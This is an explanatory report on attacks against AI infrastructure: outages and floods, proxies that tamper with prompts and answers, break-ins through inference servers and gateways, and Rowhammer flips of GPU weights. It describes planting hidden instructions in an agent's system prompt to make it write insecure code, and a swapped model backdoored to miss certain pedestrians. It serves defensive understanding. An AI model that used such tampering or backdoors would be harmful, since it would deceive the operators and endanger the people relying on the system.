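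In January 2025, when its chatbot had just become hugely popular, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily limited new registrations. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not answer questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Journalists suggested that the attackers had used a flood of traffic, but DeepSeek did not confirm this. TechRadar's *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack* called it possible, based on which systems had trouble.

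No AI company appears to have confirmed a flood of traffic as the cause of an outage in 2026. The most conspicuous failure came on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within about half an hour. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, OpenAI cited a routing error, and SpaceX blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. The coding tool Cursor also failed because it relies on Claude and Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden shared dependency.

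OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) classifies the outages as malfunctions of AI systems. The two explanations on record concern a network route and a data centre, so nothing suggests the models were at fault.

In March 2026, DeepSeek had its longest outage, which lasted more than seven hours. Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage* reports that the company gave no cause. The social network Bluesky, by contrast, confirmed that a DDoS attack disrupted it for about 24 hours that August. A group calling itself the 313 Team claimed responsibility, but Bluesky did not say who was responsible, according to TechRadar's *Bluesky reveals recent outage was caused by major DDoS attack* (2026).

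Floods against AI companies have probably continued without causing outages that the public noticed. According to *AI firms under fire as DDoS attacks surge amid global scrutiny* (Solano, 2025), the traffic-filtering company Cloudflare reported that attacks on AI platforms rose 347% in September 2025. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists generative AI services among the heavily targeted customers in the largest floods. These are a vendor's figures for attacks it blocked, and a percentage increase doesn't show how many attacks there were.

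Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer floods across all its customers from July to September 2026, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes. The number exceeding a terabit per second fell to 251, from 805 in the previous quarter, after police acted against four large networks of hijacked devices. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb could sit out a typical flood, though its parcel might arrive late.

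Operators can expect a cloud model to be unreachable fairly often even without an attack. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises a count of days on which user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Four major apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of those 51, in a quarter of 90 days. The count measures complaints rather than minutes of downtime, so some of those days may have included only a brief failure.

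### A bot detector that stopped the network

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since the one caused by a badly written search pattern in 2019. Solano notes that ChatGPT was among the services that went down. The fault began in the supply of data to a machine-learning model that scores each web request for signs of automation, and no attack was involved.

According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to judge a request. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to machines across its network. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded 200, the most the software had reserved memory for.

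The bad file affected both versions of the proxy Cloudflare was running, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites. The newer version had an availability failure, in which it crashed and returned error pages. The older version had an integrity failure, in which it kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have turned away real people.

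For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, because engineers had updated only part of the database and each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. The team suspected a huge flood of attack traffic because of this pattern and an unrelated failure of the company's status page. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, suggested a different cause, since servers were responding with internal errors, whereas a cut link would have produced no response. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had restored an older file.

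An attacker could learn from the case that disabling one supplier can make many AI services unreachable at once, without any access to the AI companies. A file that an organisation generates itself and sends across its network within minutes can also do more damage than hostile traffic, because few people think to check it. Cloudflare's remedies include validating its own configuration files as strictly as user input. An attacker would still need a way to change the file or the database behind it, which is much harder than renting the capacity to flood a network with traffic.

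The hours after a failure are also a weak point. When Cloudflare's service returned, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded its customer dashboard for a second time. OpenAI (2026) describes the same effect in an outage on 3 February, when retries slowed recovery in one region. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *f* and a program tries again up to *k* times. The average number of attempts per request is

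1 + f + f² + … + fᵏ

If clients retry a failed request up to three times, each request leads to an average of 1.9 attempts when half of all attempts fail and 4 when all of them fail. A service that has failed completely can therefore receive four times its normal traffic just as it restarts, all of it from legitimate customers.

Flood protection can block legitimate users. On 23 July 2026, maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers removed network routes and cut off traffic to a region. After the routes were restored, the provider's automatic flood protection activated in other regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors (OpenAI, 2026). An attacker who knew what activates such protection might try to trigger it instead of flooding the network link.

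### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited where they were. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

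Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars had stopped 1,593 times in the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so many must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation.

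Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Its spokesperson's figure of 7,000 crossings covers the eleven hours from noon, which is about 11 a minute. If each had needed a one-minute check, 11 assistants could have kept up on average. The backlog must therefore have come from the timing of the requests, from checks that took much longer, or from having few people on duty. At a hearing in March, the company declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars.

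Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also questions the design and wants a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. A car that pauses in a traffic lane may be safe for its passenger but still block an ambulance.

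This was also an accident, but it worked like a flood. Asking a person for help works well for one confused car but badly for hundreds, because they all join the same queue. An attacker who could confuse many cars at once, for instance by disabling traffic lights, could overload the human assistants without touching the cars or the network. The emergency line had the same weakness. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo has since added a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help.

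### Messages altered on the way

Secure web connections use a protocol called TLS, which encrypts and authenticates messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders can't read it, but it doesn't stop tampering alone. With some ciphers, an attacker who flips one bit of the scrambled text flips the same bit of the original. TLS therefore adds a tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. A certificate also lets the robot check that it has reached the right server.

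Even with TLS, the mobile operator can delay or drop the robot's messages, and can see when they pass through its network and roughly how long they are.

TLS protects a message only as far as the server it connects to, which may not belong to the model's provider. Many companies buy access to models through a reseller or a routing service. The company's system then has one secure connection to the reseller, and the reseller has another to the provider. Both connections pass every check, but the reseller holds the question and answer as plain text. Cloudflare is in a similar position, because requests "terminate at our HTTP and TLS layer" before going on to its customer. Even if an intermediary is honest, attackers can still break into its systems.

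A dishonest API proxy could add text to the prompt, send it to a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or rewrite the answer. Miao and colleagues list untrustworthy proxies as possible users of their Chatter Attack, since a proxy can insert text that makes the model write far more tokens at the customer's expense. A reseller that takes a percentage of each bill would profit from this. They did not measure how often proxies do this.

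One remedy is for the provider to sign the question it received, the name of the model and the answer, using a key that the robot can verify independently of the reseller. Including a fresh random number from the robot in the signed message would stop the reseller from replaying an old answer. The signature would expose any change along the way, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reseller delivers the message or that the model answers correctly.

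### A hostile car with valid messages

Authentication also does not help when the sender is hostile. In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles share what their sensors detect so that each can see around corners. Many systems exchange feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from laser scans. The receiving car merges these maps with its own, proposes boxes around possible vehicles and removes duplicates with the same kind of box filter that the robot's detector uses.

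In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls one of the cars and knows the victim's model. The attacker changes the numbers in its own map so that the victim proposes many false boxes. The optimisation stops raising a box's confidence once it is just above the filter's threshold, so that the remaining optimisation goes into creating more boxes. It also keeps the boxes small and near the ground, so that they pass simple plausibility checks and rarely overlap. Because the victim's latest map arrives late, the attacker uses the previous one, shifted to match how far the cars have moved.

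The team tested four perception algorithms on simulated driving data. The table gives the average time per frame and the share of frames that took longer than 1.5 seconds, the team's threshold for a safety risk. The team's test vehicle has an RTX 2080 Super graphics card, and the RTX 4090 is a faster card.

| Algorithm | No attack, RTX 2080 Super | Attack, RTX 2080 Super | Attack, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
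| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s, 99.6% | 1.29 s, 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s, 100% | 1.73 s, 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s, 15.3% | 0.48 s, 0% |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s, 96.9% | 1.04 s, 0.6% |

The paper's headline result, a slowdown of over 90 times to more than 3 seconds per frame with 100% success, is for CoAlign on the slower card. CoAlign needed 4.08 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 57 metres. The other algorithms slowed by roughly 23 to 89 times on the same card. Even the mildest result in the table, 0.48 seconds, would be far too slow for a planner that needs a new picture every 100 milliseconds.

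The test vehicle's computer processed recorded data, and no cars exchanged radio messages on a road. Much of the delay may also come from the public code that the team used. By default, the code passes at most 1,000 boxes to the filter, or about half a million comparisons, which a modern GPU can do in far less than four seconds. A faster filter might therefore remove much of the effect, but lowering the 1,000-box limit alone still left slowdowns of up to 20 times.

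ROBOSAC, a defence designed to protect integrity, made the delay worse. It looks for a car sending false data by running perception repeatedly with different groups of collaborators. This restored AttFusion's accuracy score from 0 to 0.71, but increased the slowdown from 81 times to 778 times because every repetition included the slow step.

Jamming the victim's radio would have done less harm than sending it hostile messages. The car would have lost the other cars' messages and relied on its own sensors, so it would have seen less far but still worked at normal speed. A car that keeps accepting a hostile neighbour's messages can lose its own perception as well.

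### The robot without its cloud model

If the cloud model becomes unreachable, the delivery robot still has its camera, detector, planner and brakes, so it can avoid pedestrians, follow a stored route and stop at the kerb. It can't interpret the notice on the door or use it to work out a new route, and a door that opens only on the language model's instruction stays shut. The robot could leave that parcel for later and try the next address.

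Calling a human operator helps in a flood because the mobile link still works. If the link has failed, the call fails too, unless the robot has a second connection through a different network. A citywide failure would also make every robot in the fleet call the same few operators.

An altered answer is harder to handle than a missing one because it does not trigger the robot's fallback. If a dishonest reseller changes "leave the parcel with reception" to "leave the parcel outside", the answer still arrives on time and in the usual format, so the robot puts the parcel on the pavement.

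## Break-ins through inference servers and management software

The server has to decrypt the delivery robot's question before answering it, so an attacker who can run code on the server can read the question, change the answer or shut the model down.

A serving engine such as vLLM, also called an inference server, runs alongside other programs. Gateways pass requests to several models, schedulers assign jobs to machines, visual tools help developers build applications, and monitors report on the hardware. All of them accept messages over a network. Attackers scan the internet for these programs, identify the software and version, and look for a message that makes the program run their code. That code has the same access to files, passwords and other machines as the program it came through.

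### Services that don't ask who is calling

Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, has no built-in authentication, so it accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. It isn't reachable from the internet by default, but an administrator may change that so colleagues can use the model, which also lets strangers use it.

Attackers have exploited Ray, which spreads computing jobs across a cluster of machines. Its job interface is meant to run any code a user submits, and it did not check who the user was. A public vulnerability entry from 2023 lists this as a flaw, but Ray's developers disputed that because they intended Ray only for trusted networks. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported attacks on exposed clusters under the name ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign that exploited the same missing check.

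According to Wiz, another security company, the attackers first submitted a test job that contacted an outside address, which confirmed that the cluster would run their code. Later jobs counted the processors and GPUs and searched for cloud and database passwords. The attackers then used Ray's normal scheduling feature to run their software on every machine in the cluster, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) adds that the attackers used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic. TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet* gives Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand in 2023.

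In August 2026 Oligo linked the second campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacked several open-source developer tools that March. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* describes the most direct evidence. One internet address received remote-control connections from a hijacked Ray cluster until 2 November 2025. Within two days, the account that held the campaign's tools logged in from the same address. Oligo could not establish whether the two names belong to the same people or to close collaborators.

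### Code that trusts the data it receives

Programs often convert objects into a string of bytes to store or send them, and the receiving program then rebuilds the objects, a step called deserialisation. Python's standard format for this, pickle, can include instructions to call functions during rebuilding, so opening a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code. Some common model formats use pickle. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and their labels.

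Oligo found the same weakness in messages between the parts of an inference server and named it ShadowMQ in 2025. Meta's Llama Stack had used a messaging function that unpickles whatever it receives, and outsiders could reach the connection if the operator exposed it. Meta replaced the function, but Oligo then found the same flaw in other projects, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. It had spread because developers copied code from one project to another.

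In August 2025, Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. Part of Triton exchanges data through a private block of memory, and an oversized request produced an error message that contained the block's name. An attacker could pass that name to a public function meant for users' own memory blocks, because Triton did not check whether the block was private. The attacker could then read and change internal data and eventually run code, all without logging in. NVIDIA has fixed the flaws.

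Even a model file that contains no code can be dangerous. Such a file states the size of each tensor, or block of weights, and Ollama versions before 0.17.1 did not check those sizes. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), if the stated size is larger than the actual tensor, the server reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in memory into a new model. The attacker can then have the server upload that model elsewhere, and can search it for API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

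### The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026

The open-source engine llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that lets several machines share the work of running one model. A client can ask the server to copy one tensor over another. The server normally checks that the destination lies within the memory set aside for it, but faulty versions skipped this check when the destination tensor had zero elements. The server also gave any client the addresses of its memory blocks. An attacker could therefore copy data into another part of the program's memory and crash the program or take control of it.

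The vulnerability company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw on 26 November, two days after the developers released a fix. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the National Vulnerability Database's description, gives 9.3 under the newest version of the scoring system. Neither score measures how many machines are at risk. Someone who runs llama.cpp on a single computer and has never started the RPC server is unaffected, and Faisal found no reports of attacks.

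This component has had repeated security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier one in which the server skipped all its bounds checks if a different field was zero. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes another, in which the server kept using memory it had already freed. Faisal counts the November flaw as the component's third critical one in about five weeks. The project's documentation already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network. An operator who relies on updates alone would probably need another one soon.

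### Stealing the keys from a gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company's applications a single address for many models. It holds the company's keys for each model provider and issues its own "virtual keys" to users. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and reported the results in August. It judged with high confidence that the attackers had probably entered through the gateway's exposed interface. They likely combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections, and the other could let an attacker bypass the login.

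The attackers' software then did the following:

1. It read the settings held by the running gateway and picked out provider keys, the master key and the database password.
2. It downloaded a second program and disguised it as an ordinary system process.
3. It removed rival cryptocurrency miners and prepared the processor for its own.
4. It used the database password to copy the model settings and virtual keys.
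5. It installed the attackers' own login key so that they could return later.

Updating the gateway at this point would close the original route, but the attackers would still have the stolen keys and their new login. The operator would also have to replace every key and clean or rebuild the machine.

Attackers with stolen keys can deny service to the account's owner. In a 2024 case, attackers stole cloud credentials to use language models, and the security company Sysdig estimated that the victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* notes that attackers who use up an account's quota can also block its owner from using the models. The robot's questions about doors could then go unanswered even though its own computer, the network and the provider's servers were all working.

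In Microsoft's two other cases, access to one program gave attackers a way to collect more credentials. In RAGFlow, which lets language models search a company's documents, they added hidden code to the function that saves new provider keys. An administrator who replaced a leaked key on the same machine would have given them the new one too. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they reached the control connection for Docker, the software that keeps applications in separate containers. They could then read passwords stored in the settings of other containers on the host.

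Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that has spread since April 2026. It mines cryptocurrency and uses each infected server to find more victims. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but hundreds ran a PDF converter or a source code management tool.

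### AI servers that flood other people's

Langflow is a visual tool for building language model applications. In older versions, the function that checks user-written code could run that code on the host. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) reports that attackers used this flaw to install a program that floods other systems with traffic. The program didn't mine cryptocurrency or search for further victims. It could not survive a restart, but the attackers could break in again if the operator had not updated Langflow.

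Cashdollar suggests that AI servers are useful for floods because they have fast network connections and companies often let them contact any outside address. This is plausible, but the report omits how many servers the attackers hijacked and how much traffic those servers sent. Ordinary web servers can also send floods, so the case is better evidence of poorly protected software than of any special value in AI hardware.

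### Replacing a model or its instructions

A server normally reads a model's weights from a file when it starts. An attacker who can write to that file can replace it with another model, which the server will load at the next restart. Until then the old weights remain in memory, so the change may take effect weeks after the break-in. If the model detects pedestrians, a replacement trained to miss only those in yellow coats could pass an ordinary accuracy test.

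The operator can detect a replaced file with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte does. The correct hash has to be stored where the attacker can't change it, because someone who controls the host could otherwise replace both the file and the hash.

An attacker can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the operator adds to every conversation, without altering the weights file or its hash. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes a flaw in an NVIDIA tool for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. If a developer using the tool visited a malicious website, the site could send requests through the developer's browser to the tool's local Ollama server, even though that server was not on the internet. The attacker could then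 plant hidden instructions that accompanied every message from the agent, such as an instruction to write insecure code.

Real attackers have altered AI applications, but mainly to keep their access. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) reports that attackers changed the default workflow in ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, so that it could reinfect a machine after it had been cleaned.

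None of the reports on the break-ins in this section describes an attacker replacing a model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Administrators are likely to notice a cryptocurrency miner because it uses electricity and slows the server. They would be less likely to notice a carefully altered model, which would produce only a few extra mistakes.

### Shutting a model down

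An intruder with enough control over a host can stop the model or delete its files. In March 2026, TeamPCP added code to the software it ran on hijacked clusters. The code was meant to delete the files and restart the machines if the system's clock was set to Iran's time zone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Oligo could not tell whether this ever happened.

An outsider may be able to stop a model without taking over the host. Faisal describes a second llama.cpp flaw, fixed on 21 November, that let anyone who could reach its main server hang it and use up its memory. An outsider can also do this through a program that only monitors the hardware. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors so that operators can spot problems. In Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, the security company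 Lava explains how an attacker could crash the exporter.

The exporter offered debugging pages that kept a request open for as long as the caller asked. Many such requests at once could exhaust the exporter's memory. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs, and the competition for processor time and memory could slow any model on the same host. Lava describes the slowdown as a possibility and gives no measurements. The slowdown is plausible because in one of the GRIEF tests on vLLM, a GPU sat idle between steps when the program scheduling its work couldn't get enough processor time. Strict memory and processor limits on the exporter would reduce the risk.

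Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter, with over 12,000 GPUs between them. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages. Lava found that NVIDIA's unmodified software exposed these pages too, after first assuming that operators had misconfigured the servers. NVIDIA published a security bulletin in July, and current versions leave the pages off by default.

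### How many AI services are exposed

Several companies scanned the internet for AI services, and their totals differ widely because they counted different things. Intruder, which sells scanning for exposed systems, described its scan in an article published by The Hacker News. It looked up about two million hosts in public records of web security certificates and sent the word "Hello" to every Ollama server that listed a model. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) summarises a count by Mysterium VPN. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) gives figures from the scanning company Censys for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

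| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Ollama servers that replied without asking for a login | 31% of more than 5,200 |
| Mysterium VPN | Reachable AI endpoints | 36,769, of which 2% had a web login |
| Censys | Reachable MCP services | 12,520 on 28 April; over 21,000 by 6 May |
| Lava | Servers exposing DCGM Exporter | More than 2,000 |
| Cyera | Servers probably affected by the Ollama memory leak | More than 300,000 |

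Intruder's test gives the best evidence about access, because roughly 1,600 servers did work for a stranger. Its total is much lower than Cyera's, partly because a search of certificate records misses servers without certificates. Mysterium's 2% may overstate the problem, because a service without a web login can still require a key for each request. The number of MCP services rose by about two-thirds in eight days, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

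Counts of reachable servers don't measure how many are vulnerable or have been attacked. Some of these servers are demonstrations with nothing valuable on them, and some are decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Of the MCP services Censys found, only about 90 openly advertised a tool for running commands. Several of the companies that did the counting also sell protection against the problem, which gives them a reason to present large totals.

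Decoys provide better evidence that attackers are looking for targets. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two main campaigns sent tens of thousands of requests from just two internet addresses to find out which models were available, so the number of sessions is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

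### How much of this is ordinary server security

Most of these attacks use methods already familiar to administrators of ordinary servers. The NadMesh malware searches for AI services, but XLab researchers found that 53% of its attack traffic went to Docker and Jenkins, general tools for running and building software, while attempts to run commands through MCP made up less than 1%. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) describes a campaign that used known techniques to attack Ray alongside ordinary databases and container software. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes attackers who guessed the password of a server hosting the LiteLLM gateway and installed a miner, but apparently left the gateway's more valuable contents alone.

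The security company Check Point found two further LiteLLM flaws in 2026. One let a read-only user take over the gateway, and the other let any user send the gateway's requests, along with the provider keys, to an outside server, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. An engineer at another company calls them "familiar application security failures" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*.

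Machine learning still makes some of the consequences worse. A gateway stores the keys to many services in one place. Tools such as Langflow and Ray are built to run users' code, so a missing login lets an attacker run code too, as it would in Jenkins. Altered weights or instructions can produce wrong answers that look like the model's own mistakes. The GPUs matter less, since the miners in Microsoft's cases mainly used the host's CPU.

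Four basic protections would have had different effects on these attacks. Patching means installing fixes, and authentication means checking who sends each request. Segmentation divides a network so that outsiders and unrelated machines can't reach a service. Outbound filtering limits the addresses a server can contact. The table assumes the operator had applied each protection correctly, and without the others, before the attack.

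| Case | Patching | Authentication | Segmentation | Outbound filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay 2.0 | No fix for the disputed flaw | Would have stopped strangers' jobs | Would have blocked attacks from the internet | Would have hindered mining, theft and floods |
| Microsoft's LiteLLM case | Would probably have closed the route | Attackers could probably bypass the login | Would have blocked access from the internet | Would have hindered the theft of keys and the second download |
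| Langflow botnet | Would have closed the route | A separate login in front of Langflow would have stopped strangers | Would have blocked access from the internet | Would have blocked the download and the attackers' commands |
| llama.cpp RPC flaw | Closes this flaw | Needs a separate program, since none is built in | Protects it unless the attacker is already inside | Does not prevent a crash |
| DCGM Exporter flaw | Closes the flaw | Stops anonymous requests | Stops outsiders | Has no effect on a crash |

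Segmentation is useful in every row, and the operator doesn't need to know about a flaw in advance. It failed to protect the NemoClaw users because the attack came through a browser on the same machine. Outbound filtering usually acts after the break-in, so it limits theft and misuse but does little to keep an intruder from stopping the model.

Patching prevents break-ins only if operators do it quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* notes that the LiteLLM flaw that PoeLLM probably used had a fix in April, while the attackers' broad scanning began in May, so patching within a few weeks was fast enough in that case. But Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that decoys run by Zenity Labs recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw on the day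 its fix came out.

Installing an update immediately can also be a mistake. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the project's own release system, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attackers had broken into its internal gateway, which was exposed to the internet, and found engineers' access tokens in the logs. The attackers used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete records of it.

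The malicious version was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes on the main Python package site and for about two and a half hours as a Docker image. It stole passwords and keys and ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Operators who updated automatically during those hours installed it. Waiting a day before installing routine releases would have protected them, but the same delay would have left a gateway exposed to the attacks that Zenity's decoys recorded.

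## Changing a model's weights in memory

A hash check can verify the model file on disk, but the server computes answers from a copy of the weights in GPU memory, which may stay there for weeks. If someone changes that copy, the model gives wrong answers while the file still passes the check. Restarting the server reloads the correct weights but also destroys the evidence of the change.

An intruder who controls the host can overwrite the weights in memory. Researchers have found that a program with no special privileges can also change them by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips, and that an attacker can write to memory through the small computers that manage a server. Unlike the cache errors in serving engines, these two attacks don't need a bug in the software that runs the model.

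### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. Ignoring the sign, the value is normally

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. The same flip would turn 0.01 into about 655. It would turn 1 into infinity, because the format reserves the exponent 11111 for infinity and invalid results.

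Other bits matter much less. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would rarely affect an answer.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a few hundred products normally add up to 3. If one input is 0.1 and its weight changes from 0.5 to 32,768, that product becomes about 3,277, and the next layer receives a number about a thousand times larger than usual. Many image models use the same weight at every position in the picture, so almost any image triggers the error.

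### Rowhammer and the defences against it

Computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows of one or two kilobytes. To read any part of a row, the chip has to activate the whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The memory normally refreshes every row, restoring its charge, at least once every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates a row so many times between two refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. The program never accesses the data it changes, so ordinary access permissions don't stop it.

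The weakness has grown as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of activations needed fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in the newer DDR4.

Targeted refresh is a defence inside the memory chip, which samples the rows that programs activate most often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers activate many decoy rows along with the one they care about.

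Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that are used to check whether the data in memory has changed. The version on NVIDIA's workstation cards repairs one flipped bit in a small block and detects two, but it can fail when three flip. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some cloud providers leave it off.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can read or write. It can't prevent bit flips, but it is meant to keep a compromised GPU from taking over the rest of the machine.

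### GPUHammer and the ruined classifiers

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for a decade before anyone showed it working on a separate graphics card. The attack is harder on GPUs because they take four to five times as long to reach their memory and NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, worked out the layout by timing memory accesses and used many parallel threads to activate rows fast enough. On an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, they produced eight bit flips in four memory banks, which make up about 1% of the card's memory.

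An attacker can look for weak cells by hammering their own program's memory, then free the memory containing one at the right moment so that the system puts another user's weights there, and hammer again. In tests on five image classifiers, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The GPUHammer website gives an example where accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

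An operator would soon notice a classifier that bad, so the attack was closer to sabotage than to covert manipulation. The attacker also had to run code on the same card as the victim, which the delivery robot's fellow tenants can't do because they can only send prompts to a language model. NVIDIA advised owners to turn on ECC, which could repair all the flips the team had found.

### From a flipped bit to control of the host

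Three attacks in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations and keeps each program from accessing the others' data. NVIDIA's cards store these tables in the same memory as everything else. If a bit flip makes one entry in the attacker's table point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that second table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker can then set other users' weights to any value.

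The attacker can also gain access to the computer's main memory. Two teams used this access to take over the host, in attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the main processor with high privileges, exchanges messages with the GPU through a shared region of main memory. The IOMMU restricts where the GPU can write, but it has to leave this region open, so the driver has to check what the GPU writes there. The driver used the lengths stated in those messages without checking them, so a false length made it copy too much data and overwrite its own control information. The researchers used this to gain root access, which is full administrative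 control of the computer. They found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it.

The attack still needed ECC to be off. Hammering six banks of an A6000 produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions, and each useful flip took about three hours to find. Gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than 20 seconds.

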